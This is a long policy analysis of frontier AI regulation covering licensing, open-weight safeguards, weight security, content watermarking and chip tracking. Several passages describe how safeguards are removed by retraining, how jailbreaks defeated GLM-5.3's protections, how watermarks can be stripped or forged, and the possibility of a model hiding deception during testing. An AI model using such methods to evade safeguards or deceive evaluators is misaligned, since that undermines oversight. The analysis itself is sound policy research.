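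A licensing authority could copy this by refusing any model that does worse than the last approved one on a fixed set of behavioural tests. This rule is much easier to apply than a standard of "safe enough", but it assumes the previous model was acceptable. A more capable model can also do more damage even if it misbehaves at the same rate. The comparison worked here because the tests found a problem. If the model had hidden its deception during testing, the same comparison would have favoured release.

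The case is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence of what a company will do when a rival is about to take its customers, or when its leaders disagree with its safety staff. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, and outsiders could not rerun the tests to see how close the model had come to passing.

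### Would the largest companies end up writing the rules?

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), acknowledges that support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture". The worry is that established companies may favour rules that they can afford but newcomers cannot, and that an authority may come to share the point of view of the companies it supervises.

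The objection is weak if it rests on cost alone. A first-level audit costs well under 1% of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model, and the Illinois requirement exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. Delay could hurt a newcomer more, because an established company can keep selling its older models while it waits for approval.

The worry that the authority would depend on developers is harder to answer, and the missing science makes it worse. An aviation inspector who disagrees with a manufacturer about a wing can have the wing tested, but an AI authority that doubts a developer's safety case has to rely on judgement, and the developer employs most of the people with relevant experience. The EU already has a staffing problem. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that called the office's projected staffing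 inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as a US board does for the accountants of public companies. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not secret or arbitrary. These measures would help against favouritism, but they can't create an objective standard where none exists.

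Supporters of licensing also have to compare it with voluntary schemes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that it names no government role or means of enforcement. Amodei objects that a single company can put the public at risk by ignoring a voluntary scheme. This is a good argument for compulsory rules, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's preferred rules are the right ones, so people who don't work for the applicants should set the standards.

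### What an authority could require today

Several parts of a licence need no scientific advance. Registration would give the authority a list of developers and models, much as notification does in the EU. Security rules could require controls on who can copy a model's weights, and inspectors could check those controls with ordinary information-security methods. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that developers' frameworks in Illinois must already cover the protection of unreleased weights.

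**Liability cover** is also possible now. A law could require every licensed developer to hold a fixed amount of insurance or reserves. The legislature can choose the amount without knowing the exact risk, although insurers can't price a rare catastrophe well without a history of losses. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and insist on explicit cover when they buy from frontier companies. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the rules.

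In the ratings below, the hostile party is a developer that conceals evidence, except where the table mentions the model.

| Assumption | How much depends on it | Cooperative party | Hostile party |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority knows which frontier models exist | Necessary | Currently deployable | Near-term for rented chips, requires R&D for concealed sites |
| Evidence can show that a capable model is safe enough | Necessary for a full licence | Requires R&D | Requires R&D |
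| Red-teamers can measure the effort needed to evade safeguards | Necessary for a misuse safety case | Currently deployable for known methods | Near-term, if outsiders run the tests |
| Tests can show that a new model behaves no worse than the last | Helpful | Currently deployable | Requires R&D if the model hides its behaviour |
| Auditors can confirm what the company claims | Necessary | Currently deployable for limited audits, near-term for moderate ones | Requires R&D |
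| Inspectors can check security controls | Necessary for security rules | Currently deployable | Near-term, with unannounced visits |
| Insurers can price catastrophic risk | Replaceable by a fixed legal amount | Requires R&D | Requires R&D |
| Evaluators can tell whether a company is using a new model to build the next | Necessary for a waiting period | Near-term, with evaluators inside the company | Requires R&D |

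Because nobody can yet show that a capable model is safe enough, a strict authority would refuse every such model, which amounts to the pause that Amodei opposes. A lenient one would officially endorse models on weak evidence. A provisional licence seems more workable. It would expire after a few months, require security, insurance and continued monitoring, and state that the authority has checked the developer's precautions but not established that the model is safe.

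## Can rules still bind a model once its weights are public or stolen?

The expiry of a provisional licence has practical effect only if someone can then switch the model off. A developer can do that while the weights stay only on its own servers, but not after publishing them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publication also permanently ends a developer's ability to detect misuse, ban users and repair safeguards.

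Licensing can govern the decision to publish a model's weights, but after publication, recalls and usage monitoring can't be enforced on private copies. Mandatory safeguards and watermarks built into the model last only if the new holder keeps them or can't remove them. Theft has the same effect, without the public benefits of an open release.

The law can still apply to people who use the model openly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that the EU's revised product liability directive covers companies that deploy a modified model. This liability gives a bank or a hospital a reason to keep the safeguards, but it won't deter a criminal running a private copy.

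### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates of the gap depend on what they measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

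Epoch AI's cybersecurity index covers only skills relevant to hacking and defence. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the index's best open-weight model in October, with 160 points. It scored between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), which put it six to seven months behind. The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

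Based on its own hacking tests, AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December it found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, at attacking three simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because public test questions end up in training data. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released.

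If a licensing authority blocks a closed model, an open-weight model with similar abilities will probably appear within three to seven months, unless the authority can stop that one too. A refusal therefore delays access to those abilities by roughly that long. The laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices took longer than this, at more than a year.

### Safeguards meant to stay in the weights

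A developer who publishes weights needs safeguards that users can't easily train away. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and a small amount of further training makes the model comply again. Researchers have tried three approaches that are more durable.

- **Filtering the training data** removes dangerous material before pre-training, so that the model never learns it.
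- **Removing knowledge after training**, often called unlearning, scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes dangerous text and tries to leave its other signals alone.
- **Training for resistance** simulates an attack. The developer disturbs the model's internal signals in ways that bring out the unwanted behaviour, and trains it to behave properly anyway.

The two approaches that start from a finished model have done badly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training can consistently undo the effects of existing methods within several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. These methods seem to hide the knowledge without destroying it.

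O'Brien and colleagues then tested filtering against a much longer attack than earlier studies used. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all the data and others on filtered data. Their filter flagged the 8.42% of pre-training documents that contained two or more terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strictest version discarded all flagged documents. Another used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

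The team measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that stands in for weapons-related knowledge. A model could score 46% on the standard test by always choosing the longest answer, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also used a harder format that doesn't show the model the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

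Next, the researchers simulated an attack by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best after-training methods. Even harmless retraining on encyclopaedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, one of those methods, but did not weaken the filtered models. A company adapting a model for ordinary business could therefore remove an after-training safeguard by accident.

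Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle. The attack used 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training, or about 0.06% of the original compute. It took less than a day on two chips. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its provider once the modification uses one-third of the original compute, about 600 times what this attack used. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be a bigger obstacle than compute. The public research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

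Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing it in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) improved the method by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which loses less harmless text. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much retraining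 data as undoing a leading unlearning method.

Token filtering worked better on larger models, but as models grew, an attacker needed a smaller share of the original training compute to restore the filtered knowledge. Both studies used models far below frontier scale. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute example is nearly 60 times the size of the largest model in these experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, warns that a filtered model may find the missing knowledge through online search.

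Casper and Mindermann describe filtering training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. It should work best for specialised facts that appear in a small share of documents, as in biology. It would probably do less against hacking, where the evidence of danger from open-weight models is clearest, because the relevant knowledge overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

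### Keeping closed weights from being stolen

A developer that doesn't publish its weights still has to prevent theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attack a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
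| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that the fifth security level was not yet achievable and would need new research and help from national security agencies. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security to roughly the third level, which was meant to stop most criminals and other non-state groups but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Companies seldom publish enough for outsiders to tell whether they have since reached the fourth level.

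One simple and useful defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the developer's network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours through a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but a limit of one megabyte per second would extend that to nearly 12 days and give the developer time to notice. Anthropic's 2025 measures included early controls of this kind. They don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device, so a developer also has to restrict physical access and the number of people who can copy the weights.

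Theft matters most for models that are well ahead of anything people can download. If an open-weight equivalent will appear in four months, good security protects only a four-month lead. Security matters much more for the stronger models that companies keep for internal use.

### Should governments restrict open release?

Supporters of restriction can point to GLM-5.3. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was delaying the release of the weights to complete safety work. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers had found similar problems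 in GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

Misuse can also be cheap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

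Restricting access to a model can give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models has made the debate over such limits irrelevant. That seems too strong, because defenders found those flaws with a head start of only a few months, though this is weaker evidence of how many organisations installed the fixes.

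Opponents of restricting open weights point to the benefits that would be lost. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but uses them for some of its own safety research, and O'Brien's team released its models so that others could study them. Open weights also let hospitals and governments keep sensitive data on their own machines, and they put downward pressure on prices. One long run of AISI's hacking tests cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model was less capable.

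Gomes also argues that restricting open weights could reduce safety. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have AI chips in them. Countries without such facilities can download a small model and adapt it. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, users may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unmonitored copies. As evidence, Gomes cites a US case involving at least $160 million of smuggled chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff used prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade controls, but employees who use a prohibited chatbot are mostly not the people regulators worry about, and neither example shows that restricting weights would increase serious misuse.

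Gomes also points out that users can remove safeguards from a closed model if its provider lets them fine-tune it, but the provider can inspect the training data and close their accounts.

Jurisdiction is a harder problem for supporters of restriction because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. An American or European ban on domestic releases would burden local researchers while leaving those models available. The case for restriction is much stronger when a model would be the first to make some dangerous ability freely available. A release rule could therefore depend on what a model adds to the models already available for download.

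### Could the chips carry the rules?

Gomes proposes a compromise in which weights circulate freely and hardware enforces limits on their use. Chips would sign records of the training they perform, using the attestation methods described in a later section, and would restrict large workloads that lack such a record. A company that retrained a published model or ran thousands of copies would then leave evidence, even though the original developer no longer controlled the model.

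This could work for large deployments on new chips. It is much weaker against the retraining that removes safeguards, because that needs very little computing. A limit low enough to catch a day's work on two chips would also cover a vast number of ordinary users. Existing chips would remain in use, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. Gomes acknowledges that old hardware and civil liberties are problems for the scheme.

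In the ratings below, a hostile party is a thief or a user who tries to remove the safeguards.

| Assumption | How much depends on it | Cooperative party | Hostile party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone controls the weights | Necessary for recalls and usage monitoring | Currently deployable for closed models | Near-term against criminals, requires R&D against leading states; impossible after publication |
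| Filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model | Necessary if open release depends on the model's ignorance | Near-term for biology, requires R&D for hacking | Requires R&D |
| Knowledge removal survives later training | Helpful alongside filtering | Requires R&D, since harmless retraining can undo it | Requires R&D |
| Resistance training withstands modification | Helpful alongside filtering | Requires R&D | Requires R&D |
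| Chips can enforce limits on published models | Necessary for the hardware proposal | Requires R&D | Speculative for small workloads and existing chips |

Staged release needs none of these techniques. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in October and published the weights in November. A law could require such a delay, and require outside testers to try retraining the model for harmful purposes while the developer can still keep the weights private.

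## Can watermarks and labels show which content was made by AI?

A government that can't control who runs a model can still try to make the model's output recognisable. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video these systems produce in a form that software can read. The companies must also make sure that people can detect the content as artificial.

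The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Four tests and two layers

The marking has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) define the four tests:

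- **Effective** marking lets people tell the provider's output from other content.
- **Reliable** marking gives the right answer under normal conditions, for all the kinds of content the system produces.
- **Robust** marking still gives the right answer after ordinary editing and deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable** marking works across different companies' systems.

A company that marks its output but offers no way to detect the marks does not comply. The duty does not cover source code or very short outputs, such as single words and image captions.

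In June 2026 a group of independent experts finished a voluntary code that shows companies how to comply. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, conclude that for most content no single technique passes all four tests. Companies that sign the code therefore mark images, audio, video and formatted documents such as PDFs in two ways. The first is provenance metadata, signed information attached to a file that records how the file was made. The second is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself. Plain text has nowhere to attach metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and very short text gets neither. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters discussed the cutoff with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

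The code doesn't set a maximum error rate for any of this. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) says that common benchmarks don't exist yet, so companies will at first judge their marks by their own tests. The EU is still drafting shared technical standards, as *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网科技, 2026) noted on the day the grace period ended. The European Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance, and says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Companies that don't sign have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

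China and California have chosen different rules.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2026 | September 2025 | August 2026, extended in September |
| Plain text | Hidden watermark, under the code | Visible label | Not covered |
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark, under the code | Visible label and a record in the file's metadata | Embedded record of origin |
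| Who provides or runs the check | Providers offer a detector | Platforms look for the metadata | Providers offer a free tool, and large platforms must look from January 2027 |

China's rules depend least on new technology. A visible label needs no detector, and the rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. To handle uncertainty, the rules have platforms label content as AI-generated if they find metadata identifying it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares that it is, and as suspected AI-generated if they find other traces of AI generation.

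The California act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment, SB 1000, removed that limit on 30 September with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), published before the amendment, gave the penalty as $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. SB 1000 also renamed the "AI detection tool" the "disclosure verification tool", according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The new name is more accurate, because the tool can confirm that a file carries a record but can't find AI content that has none. TechInformed quotes the bill's finding that provenance technology "is still developing".

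Of the three, only the EU requires a hidden mark in ordinary text, which is the hardest kind to make work.

### Signed metadata

Provenance metadata relies on digital signatures, a mature technology. When an AI system produces an image, its software computes a short code, called a hash, from the file. Changing even one pixel changes the hash. The provider then uses a private key that only it holds to sign the hash and a statement such as "made with this system on this date". Anyone can use the matching public certificate to check that the provider signed the statement and that the file is unchanged.

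The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Camera makers and photo-editing software also use it. The news-standards body IPTC considers it the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata.

Such a record is very hard to forge as long as the private key stays secret, but the record is easily lost. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and re-saving the image or converting it to another format can also remove it. Signed metadata is therefore reliable and interoperable but hardly robust. When a model runs on the user's own computer, the user may be able to extract the key, and the code makes an exception to its key-security rule for this case.

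### How a text watermark works

A text watermark has to survive copying and pasting, so it must be in the choice of words. Often several words would fit equally well, and a language model normally picks one at random. A watermarking system replaces the random numbers used for that choice with numbers that someone with a secret key can reproduce later.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, does this with a small tournament for each token. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* illustrates it with a model that has written "The weather today is cold and" and is about to generate the next word.

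1. **List the candidates.** The model gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%.
2. **Assign secret bits.** The system feeds the key and the preceding words into a random-number generator, which gives each candidate three bits. "Grey" gets 1, 0, 1 and "overcast" gets 0, 1, 0. The same key and the same preceding words always produce the same bits.
3. **Draw the entrants.** The system draws eight entrants according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times. "Grey" takes four of the eight places.
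4. **Run the tournament.** The entrants meet in pairs. The one with the higher first bit goes through, and chance settles ties. The second round compares second bits and the final compares third bits. "Grey" beats "overcast" in the final and becomes the next word.
5. **Check the text later.** Someone with the key works out the bits for every word in a passage. About half the bits in unmarked text should be ones. Watermarked text has more, because words with ones tended to win.

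In Raschka's seven-word sentence, 16 of the 21 bits are ones, where chance would give 10 or 11. Changing "today" to "now" and "grey" to "overcast" reduces the count to 12. In a real system the damage would be greater, because each changed word also helps determine the bits of the words that follow it. Seven words are far too few for a real verdict, so a detector needs a longer passage.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the company's version of SynthID-Text. The watermark contains no information about the user, and because it adds no tokens, the text costs the same to produce. The evidence so far is against critics who argue that any interference with word choice must make the writing worse. Google DeepMind watermarked some of its Gemini model's responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings, and people who compared marked and unmarked answers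 side by side saw no difference in quality. Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts. This evidence comes mostly from people who built or promoted the technique, but a test on real users is still better evidence than an argument from principle.

### What a detector's score means

The statistics are easier to follow with an older design called a green-list watermark. Before each token, the key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, and the system nudges the model towards green. A writer who doesn't know the key will choose green tokens about half the time. The detector counts the green tokens and calculates how surprising the total is:

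z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which the count varies through luck. In a passage of 200 tokens, luck would give about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, then

z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2.

About one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score this high. If someone rewrites the passage and 40% of the signal survives, the excess falls from 30 green tokens to 12, and z falls to 12 / 7.07 ≈ 1.7. About one in 22 unmarked passages would score at least that high, so the result is weak evidence that the passage was watermarked.

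Whoever runs the detector has to choose a threshold score above which it reports a watermark. The table shows roughly how many passages a platform would wrongly flag if it checked a billion written by humans, each 200 tokens long, and how many watermarked passages it would catch at the same threshold.

| Score needed | Human passages wrongly flagged, per billion | Marked passages caught | Marked passages caught after rewriting |
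|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 45 million | Over 99% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.3 million | 90% | 9% |
| 4.24 | 11,000 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 290 | 21% | Under 0.1% |

None of these settings is good for screening everything on a large platform, because a low setting wrongly flags text written by millions of people and a high one misses most of the watermarked text even before anyone edits it. As in the search for undeclared training runs, the detector is more useful for checking the few documents that someone already has reason to doubt.

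Watermarks are much easier to detect in longer passages. At the same share of green tokens, z doubles when the text is four times as long, so 800 tokens would score about 8.5, or 3.4 after rewriting. The rewritten text would need about 1,250 tokens to get back to 4.24. The code's cutoff of 200 tokens is therefore close to the shortest length at which a watermark of this strength is useful, and well below the length at which it is reliable.

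False alarms are more likely than the formula suggests, for two reasons. First, the formula treats every token as separate evidence, but a repeated phrase produces the same green tokens each time, so a good detector has to count it only once. Second, each company has its own key, so a fact-checker has to run a separate detector for each company. With 50 detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of one in 90,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in 1,800.

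### What Claude's watermark can and can't show

Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in its watermark, which relies on the model having a choice of words. Factual passages offer fewer choices. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, only "Mathematica" fits, so that word can't carry the watermark. Code is similar because a different symbol could break the program, although comments in the code can carry some of the pattern. Short passages contain too few choices for the watermark to work, and a rewrite that replaces every word removes it.

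Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that output from six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark when a user changes the settings that control how random the model's choices are. The warning doesn't cover newer models.

Human writing can also end up watermarked. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams could add an AI watermark to their own press releases by using Claude to tidy or translate them. The risk seems small for light proofreading, because Anthropic explains that the watermark exists only in words Claude chooses, and a few corrected commas seldom give a detector enough evidence. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a journalist who writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it will publish watermarked English text,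 even though the ideas and facts are the journalist's own.

A positive watermark test means Claude was probably involved at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote an article or heavily edited it. A university that punishes students for using AI to write essays but allows them to use it for translation could not enforce that rule with a watermark alone.

### Removal and forgery

Ordinary editing weakens watermarks, and some people will also try to remove them deliberately. *Watermarks in the Sand*, by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), proved that under fairly natural assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark while keeping the content's quality. The result applies to both text and images, even if the attacker never learns the watermark's key. It doesn't show that removal is always easy or that most people would bother, but it means regulators shouldn't expect further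 engineering to produce a watermark that nobody can remove.

Watermarks can also be forged. Someone who can add a false mark to a genuine document could make it look like AI output and so discredit it. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev both removed and forged text watermarks for less than $50, with an average success rate above 80%. They attacked designs related to the green list, so we can't infer from this figure how easily someone could forge Claude's mark. But their attack shows that keeping the key secret isn't always enough to protect a watermark.

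By June 2026 the EU code, drafted by Bontcheva and colleagues, treated these attacks as a normal part of the problem. Companies that sign it must assess how well their marks resist copying, removal and modification, and promise not to offer tools meant to get around the marks. They choose which attacks to test from plausible real-world threats, so, as with capability tests, a company will report good results if it picks weak attacks.

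The code also covers forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in content that has no mark. Commercial AI-text detectors work this way, for example by checking for phrases that models overuse. If forensic detection worked well, it would solve the removal problem because it doesn't need a mark. The drafters judged it not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements and made it optional.

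### Who can check, and what a missing mark means

The four tests can conflict. Marking is more effective if everyone can use the detector, but an attacker with unlimited access can keep altering a file until the detector stops recognising it. The code therefore encourages limits on how often someone can query a detector. It also lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, because the results may mislead the public.

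Anthropic has used this exception. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata with a free online tool. But as of early December 2026 the text detector was in private preview, open to regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, European civil society groups and some business customers, so an ordinary reader couldn't use it to check a suspicious article. The Commission's guidelines say the duty is meant to help people tell AI content from other content, and for plain text that purpose is still mostly unmet.

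Even experts may not know which detector to use, so fact-checkers now upload an image to each company's system in turn, according to IPTC. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make this easier. They can adopt a common way to send queries to the right detector, add a public signpost to the content that names the detector, or build a shared detector. This looks like ordinary engineering, though an attacker could also use a public signpost to learn which watermark to remove.

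If no detector finds anything, the content could still come from AI. It may be too short for a detector to work, or someone may have rewritten it or taken a screenshot. It may also come from an older model, a company that ignores the law, or an open-weight model whose user has switched the watermark off.

A missing mark is weaker evidence of human authorship when fewer AI texts carry marks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of the articles in a collection come from AI, and 60% of those carry a mark that the detector can find. If an article has no mark, the chance that it came from AI falls from 50% to about 29%, which is useful evidence but far from proof that a person wrote it. Now suppose half of a collection of anonymous political posts come from AI, but only 5% of those carry a mark because most of the people who generated them took care to avoid marks. A missing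 mark then lowers the chance only from 50% to 49%.

If people get used to seeing labels on AI content, they may start to treat unlabelled content as genuine, which would help anyone who removes a label.

### Labelling honest use and catching deceivers

Not all supporters of marking claim that it will stop fraud. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, presents the state's act as another tool for voters and journalists, and acknowledges that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation. The policy is reasonable by that modest standard. Most people who use AI have no reason to hide it, or don't care enough to try. If their pictures and articles carry marks by default, platforms can label a great deal of content at little cost, and a newspaper can check whether a reader's photograph came from an AI tool.

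Marking works much less well against people who intend to deceive, because they can choose a tool that doesn't mark its output or remove the mark afterwards. Honest users may also have a reason to avoid marks. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge on evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated, so a company that sells advertising could lose money by leaving the label on.

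How well watermarking works also depends on the medium. A one-megapixel colour image contains three million numbers, and a watermark can change many of them slightly without anyone noticing. Ten seconds of CD-quality audio has 441,000 samples per channel. A 200-token passage has only 200 choices, many of them dictated by grammar or facts. An image or a recording can therefore hold a much stronger signal, which can still be detected after compression or cropping removes part of it. Text lacks that spare signal, and a person can reword it with no loss of quality.

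With audio, it is often hard to run a detector in time. Someone who gets a phone call in a relative's cloned voice has no file to upload. Even a perfect watermark wouldn't help them unless the phone or the network checked the call as it happened.

In these ratings, the hostile party is someone who wants to pass off AI content as genuine, or genuine content as AI.

| Technique | How much depends on it | Cooperative party | Hostile party |
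|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata on files | Necessary for the code's first layer | Currently deployable | Currently deployable against forgery while the key is secret, but no protection against removal |
| Watermarks in images and video | Necessary where metadata gets lost | Currently deployable | Requires R&D |
| Watermarks in audio | Necessary where metadata gets lost | Currently deployable for files, near-term for live calls | Requires R&D |
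| Watermarks in long prose | Necessary, since plain text has no other mark | Currently deployable | Speculative, since rewriting removes them |
| Watermarks in short or factual text | Helpful | Requires R&D | Speculative |
| One check that covers every provider | Necessary for use by the public | Near-term | Requires R&D, since open access helps attackers |
| Forensic detection of unmarked content | Helpful for labelling, necessary for catching deceivers | Requires R&D | Requires R&D |

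A labelling law is of some use even if watermarking works less well than its supporters hope, because signed metadata and visible labels will still identify much of the AI content that nobody is trying to disguise. But a law that relied on marks to identify disinformation, or that let courts treat unmarked recordings as genuine, would fail against anyone who made an effort to avoid or remove the marks.

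Another approach for photographs and recordings is to mark the genuine ones. From 2028, manufacturers that sell cameras and recorders in California will have to let users embed a record of origin at the time of capture. Deceivers have good reason to remove an AI label, but photographers who want to be believed will want to keep this record. The record can't rule out that the scene was staged or that the camera was pointed at a screen. And for many years most genuine pictures will come from devices that don't embed a record, so a missing one won't be evidence of a fake.

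## Can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

An AI chip can help show where it is by using the same kind of signature that a camera can use to sign a record of where a picture came from. The US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the controls apply at the point of sale, and chips can move afterwards. As Ansari points out, the controls rest on the assumption that someone can check who has the chips after the sale and notice when they pass through a third country. The controls provide no way to do either.

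### How many chips do smugglers move?

According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Chips are easy to divert partly because they change hands so often. In an interview for Tavenner's (2026) *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, mostly outside the US. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traces routes into China that include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million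 reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

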